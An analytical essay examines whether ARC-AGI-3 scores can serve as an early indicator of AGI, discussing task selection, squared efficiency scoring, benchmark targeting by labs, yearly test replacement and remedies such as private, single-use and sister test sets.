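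ARC Prize kept to this position in September, when it called GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but did not claim that the model was AGI. It pointed out that the games have predictable rules and fixed goals, and so don't represent the complexity of the real world. TNW quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize did not change its standard after the fact, but its claim was hard to refute from the start. ARC Prize referred to "real progress towards AGI" without specifying which other abilities should improve or by when. Outsiders also can't check whether a company met the condition about training, because companies keep their training data secret.

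Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating the benchmark would not mean AGI had arrived. But while it remained unsolved, he says, people could be very confident that AGI had not arrived. On this view, a low score is more informative than a high one, which is a drawback for an early indicator because the warning has to come from rising scores.

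A low score is also a poor guide to how long it will stay low. In April 2026, one could conclude from the scores that AGI had not arrived, but not that models would take years to master the games. Users in a forum thread begun by intenex quote Chollet as saying he expected saturation in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted the benchmark. They also quote him as saying that progress was about twice as fast as he had expected.

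### Choosing tasks that models fail

ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A benchmark built this way can exaggerate how much the next model has improved.

Suppose designers write 1,000 tasks and try them on the best existing model, which solves 700. They keep the 300 failures as their benchmark, so the old model scores 0% on it. A new model then solves 800 of the 1,000, a gain of 10 percentage points. Its score on the benchmark depends on which 800 it solves.

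If the new model solves every task the old one did, its 100 extra successes are all among the 300 benchmark tasks, so it scores 33%. If its successes are independent of the old model's, it scores 80% on the benchmark, the same as its overall success rate.

| Model | All 1,000 tasks | Benchmark, if the new model solves all the old one did | Benchmark, if successes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
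| Old model, first run | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Old model, second run | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| New model | 80% | 33% | 80% |

Either way, a 10-point gain looks like a big jump. The second run of the old model shows why the last column is misleading. If luck decides which tasks a model solves, the designers have collected the tasks on which the old model was unlucky, and it would score 70% on another try without having improved.

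ARC Prize filtered its tasks less strictly than this. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed tasks that programs from 2020 had solved, but not everything the latest language models could do. During a preview of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that random search could beat a few of the games, and planned to make later games more resistant to it. Choosing the format was also a kind of selection, since ARC Prize turned to interactive games partly because they test abilities that models lacked.

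Testing models that played no part in the selection can show whether earlier models failed the games by bad luck. If they did, the new models should score much higher straight away. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the launch, still scored below half a percent. The weakness was evidently real, so luck can't explain the later rise.

Selection can still magnify a real gain. In the example, keeping only 300 of the 1,000 tasks makes the gain look 3.3 times as large as it was, even if luck played no part. Nobody can calculate this factor for ARC-AGI-3, because the full pool would have to include all the unfamiliar tasks that models could already do. So Astra's 62.7% shows a large gain at games of this kind, but not that its general ability to handle new problems rose by 62 points.

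### How steep scoring makes steady progress look sudden

ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by squaring the model's efficiency relative to people, which exaggerates late improvements. A model that cuts its actions on a level from four times the human number to twice the human number raises its score from 6% to 25%, a gain of 19 points. Halving its actions again raises the score to 100%, a gain of 75 points.

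Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four months and needs half as many actions as the last. The first generation needs eight times as many actions as a human and scores zero, because ARC Prize stops it at five times the human number. The next three generations score 6%, 25% and 100%. Three-quarters of the rise comes in the last four months of the year, although the models improved at a constant rate.

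ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to model actions because it considers half marks too generous for a model that needs twice as many actions as a person. Squaring is a reasonable way to separate near-human play from clumsy play, but it makes the score a poor tool for dating a change in the pace of progress. It also magnifies the effect of bad luck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes at least one level in which an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing. If that choice adds 10 actions to a level that takes a person 20, the player's efficiency is 67% but the score is 44%.

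The formula probably explains less of the actual rise than the example suggests, because leading models tend to either fail a game or play it about as efficiently as a person. Squaring doesn't change the score for a failed level, which is 0%, or for a level played at human efficiency, which is 100%. Much of the rise must therefore come from levels that models could not finish before. Plotting the share of levels finished beside the official score would show how much.

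### Training on a watched indicator

AI companies have good reason to want a high ARC-AGI score, which may make the score less reliable as an early indicator. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

In the forum thread, a user quotes Chollet as writing in February 2026 that ARC-AGI-3 scores would rise fast if the big labs targeted it directly, "like they did for ARC-2". A month later he said that a rapid rise would mean real progress. The two statements are compatible only given his condition about training. The score alone doesn't show whether a rise comes from better reasoning or from practice on similar games.

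Small networks trained only on ARC data give some idea of how much practice alone can achieve. Cognizant reports that eight of its transformers together solved about 80% of the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Taking that figure as a sign of wider progress would have been a serious mistake, because the networks can only do grid puzzles.

Large language models are different, because their ARC scores rose along with their results in mathematics and programming. Targeting a benchmark can also lead to progress on other tasks. ARC Prize offers prizes to draw researchers to a problem it considers neglected. If they find a better way for a model to explore or keep track of what it has learned, companies will use it in their products. However, ARC Prize is trying to speed up research on an ability while also measuring how fast that ability arrives, so its scores won't show how fast AI is improving in areas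 without such incentives.

### A new test every year

Vahdati and colleagues describe each new version of ARC-AGI as a response to limitations that progress on the previous one revealed. ARC Prize says it measures the gap between AI and human-level intelligence, which changes as AI improves. The games test exploration and choosing goals, which the grid puzzles did not. The next version may test open-ended innovation or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

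As The Decoder notes, scores on ARC-AGI-3 can't be compared with scores on the first two versions, so a forecaster has three short series instead of one long one. Regularly replacing the test also more or less guarantees jumps in scores. If designers always set the new test just beyond what the best models can do, scores on each version will start near zero and then rise steeply, even if AI improves at a steady pace. A jump on the latest version then shows that progress has continued, which most people would have expected anyway, but not that it has sped up.

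Replacing a saturated test is still better than keeping it. Statistical offices have the same problem with price indexes, because the basket of goods goes out of date. They price the old and new baskets over the same period and use that overlap to join the two series. ARC Prize could try this with its scores, since it tests many new models on more than one version of its benchmark.

The method needs models that score in the middle of both tests, but there are few of them because models almost reach the top of ARC-AGI-2 before they begin to score on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Smaller models that score between 60% and 80% on ARC-AGI-2 still score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3.

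### What the games leave out

Alberto also asks how a model could do so badly at simple games when, by OpenAI's account, it had carried out the final training of a smaller model by itself. The harness was part of the reason. But useful work also depends on things the games leave out by design, including specialist knowledge, tools and the ability to persist with a long project.

AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, includes all three. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it simulates business projects lasting several weeks. The model can search through thousands of files, such as spreadsheets, chat logs and interview transcripts, and take up to 500 turns on one task. On many such projects, a model that knew a lot about accounting might need to improvise very little, while one that knew nothing about it would do badly, however quickly it could learn a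 game.

Puzzles are also structured differently from many practical tasks. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that each grid task must have a single correct solution, found by looking for the simplest rule that fits. A marketing plan or a bridge design has many acceptable solutions, and the simplest may not be among them.

Defenders of the benchmark can reply that adapting to new problems only has to be the limiting factor in useful work, not sufficient for it. In a factory with plenty of materials and one slow machine, speeding up that machine raises output. Similarly, language models already have a lot of knowledge and access to many tools, so getting better at handling new problems might make them useful for much more.

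Whether adaptation is the limiting factor depends on the job. It evidently wasn't for much commercial programming in early 2026. It is more likely to be in work where the problems keep changing, such as exploratory research or managing an emergency. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore more useful for predictions about that kind of work than for predictions about total AI revenue.

### What forecasters use

Forecasters mostly rely on other evidence. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has based its timelines largely on METR's time horizons. These measure tasks by how long they take a person, so a forecaster who thinks the important threshold is a month-long programming project can extend the trend from hours to a month. They can't do the same with ARC-AGI, because no score on it corresponds to a month of work.

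Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks its users when an AI system will first meet a written list of conditions. For its question on "weakly general AI", these include passing a conversation test, doing well on a school mathematics exam and learning the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. The last condition loosely resembles ARC-AGI-3, although the game is famous. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about specific outcomes. Such forecasters can take ARC-AGI scores into account, but readers usually can't tell from the published probabilities how much weight the forecasters gave those scores.

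Composite indexes such as Epoch's reduce the risk of relying on one test, but a new ability that shows up first on one test will barely change their scores. None of the nine tests in version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index is a version of ARC-AGI.

Some people extrapolate from ARC-AGI scores. After Sol's result in July, Alberto remarked that extending the line on the chart would put saturation of ARC-AGI-3 at the end of the year, and saturation came even sooner. But this successfully predicted only the benchmark's own scores, which is much easier than using them to predict something else.

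### Making the signal more reliable

One way to protect a benchmark is to make the hidden tasks unlike the public ones. ARC Prize did this for ARC-AGI-3 and also kept most of the games secret, whereas most of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2 are public. ARC Prize mentions a prize-winning entrant who found the public games an unreliable guide to his leaderboard score, which we would expect if practicing on them helps little. This protection is weaker against a company that generates thousands of varied games of its own. Outsiders also have to trust ARC Prize, because they can't inspect the hidden games.

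Artificial Analysis has given more weight to private questions, a change it said in September 2026 was meant to prevent gaming. In version 5, which followed that autumn, private tests appear to make up about 60% of the weight. This should reduce the effect of leaked answers, but the tests cover familiar kinds of work, so a company can still practise on similar tasks, and the questions pass through the companies' own computers. Comparing public and private scores can also help detect contamination, which is a likely explanation if a new model gains 15 points on the public tests and only three on the private ones.

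ARC Prize could go further by using single-use test sets. It would test a group of models on new games once, then publish the games so that anyone could judge whether they were fair and really new. Recruiting people to try the games is affordable. ARC Prize paid testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so 2,893 attempts cost about $37,000 and produced 135 usable games. At that rate, testing a new set of 55 would cost about $15,000, less than Astra's cheapest run. The designers' time would probably cost more.

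A new set may also be harder or easier than the last one. To correct for this, testers can run an older model on both sets. If it scores 30% on the first and 20% on the second, the second is harder, so 40% on the second is a better result for a new model than 40% on the first.

A sister test would deal with targeting more directly. Another group of designers would write games that require the same abilities but look different, and would keep them away from leaderboards and prizes. If scores rose by 60 points on ARC-AGI-3 but by only five on the sister test, most of the gain would be specific to ARC-AGI-3. The sister test would be useful only while companies ignored it, and publishing its results would attract their attention, so its owners would have to report rarely and avoid turning it into a rival benchmark.

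None of these remedies helps if people decide only afterwards what a jump was supposed to predict, so someone has to register a prediction before the scores come in. For example, they could predict that the best score on Epoch's index will rise by at least 22 points in the year after a model first passes 50% on the next version of ARC-AGI, compared with about 15 points at the usual pace. They would also have to predict what will happen if no model passes 50%, since otherwise nobody could count the misses. Registering predictions takes little effort, but with one new version a year, collecting ten would take a decade. Similar predictions for other novel-task benchmarks, such as AutumnBench, would build up a record sooner.
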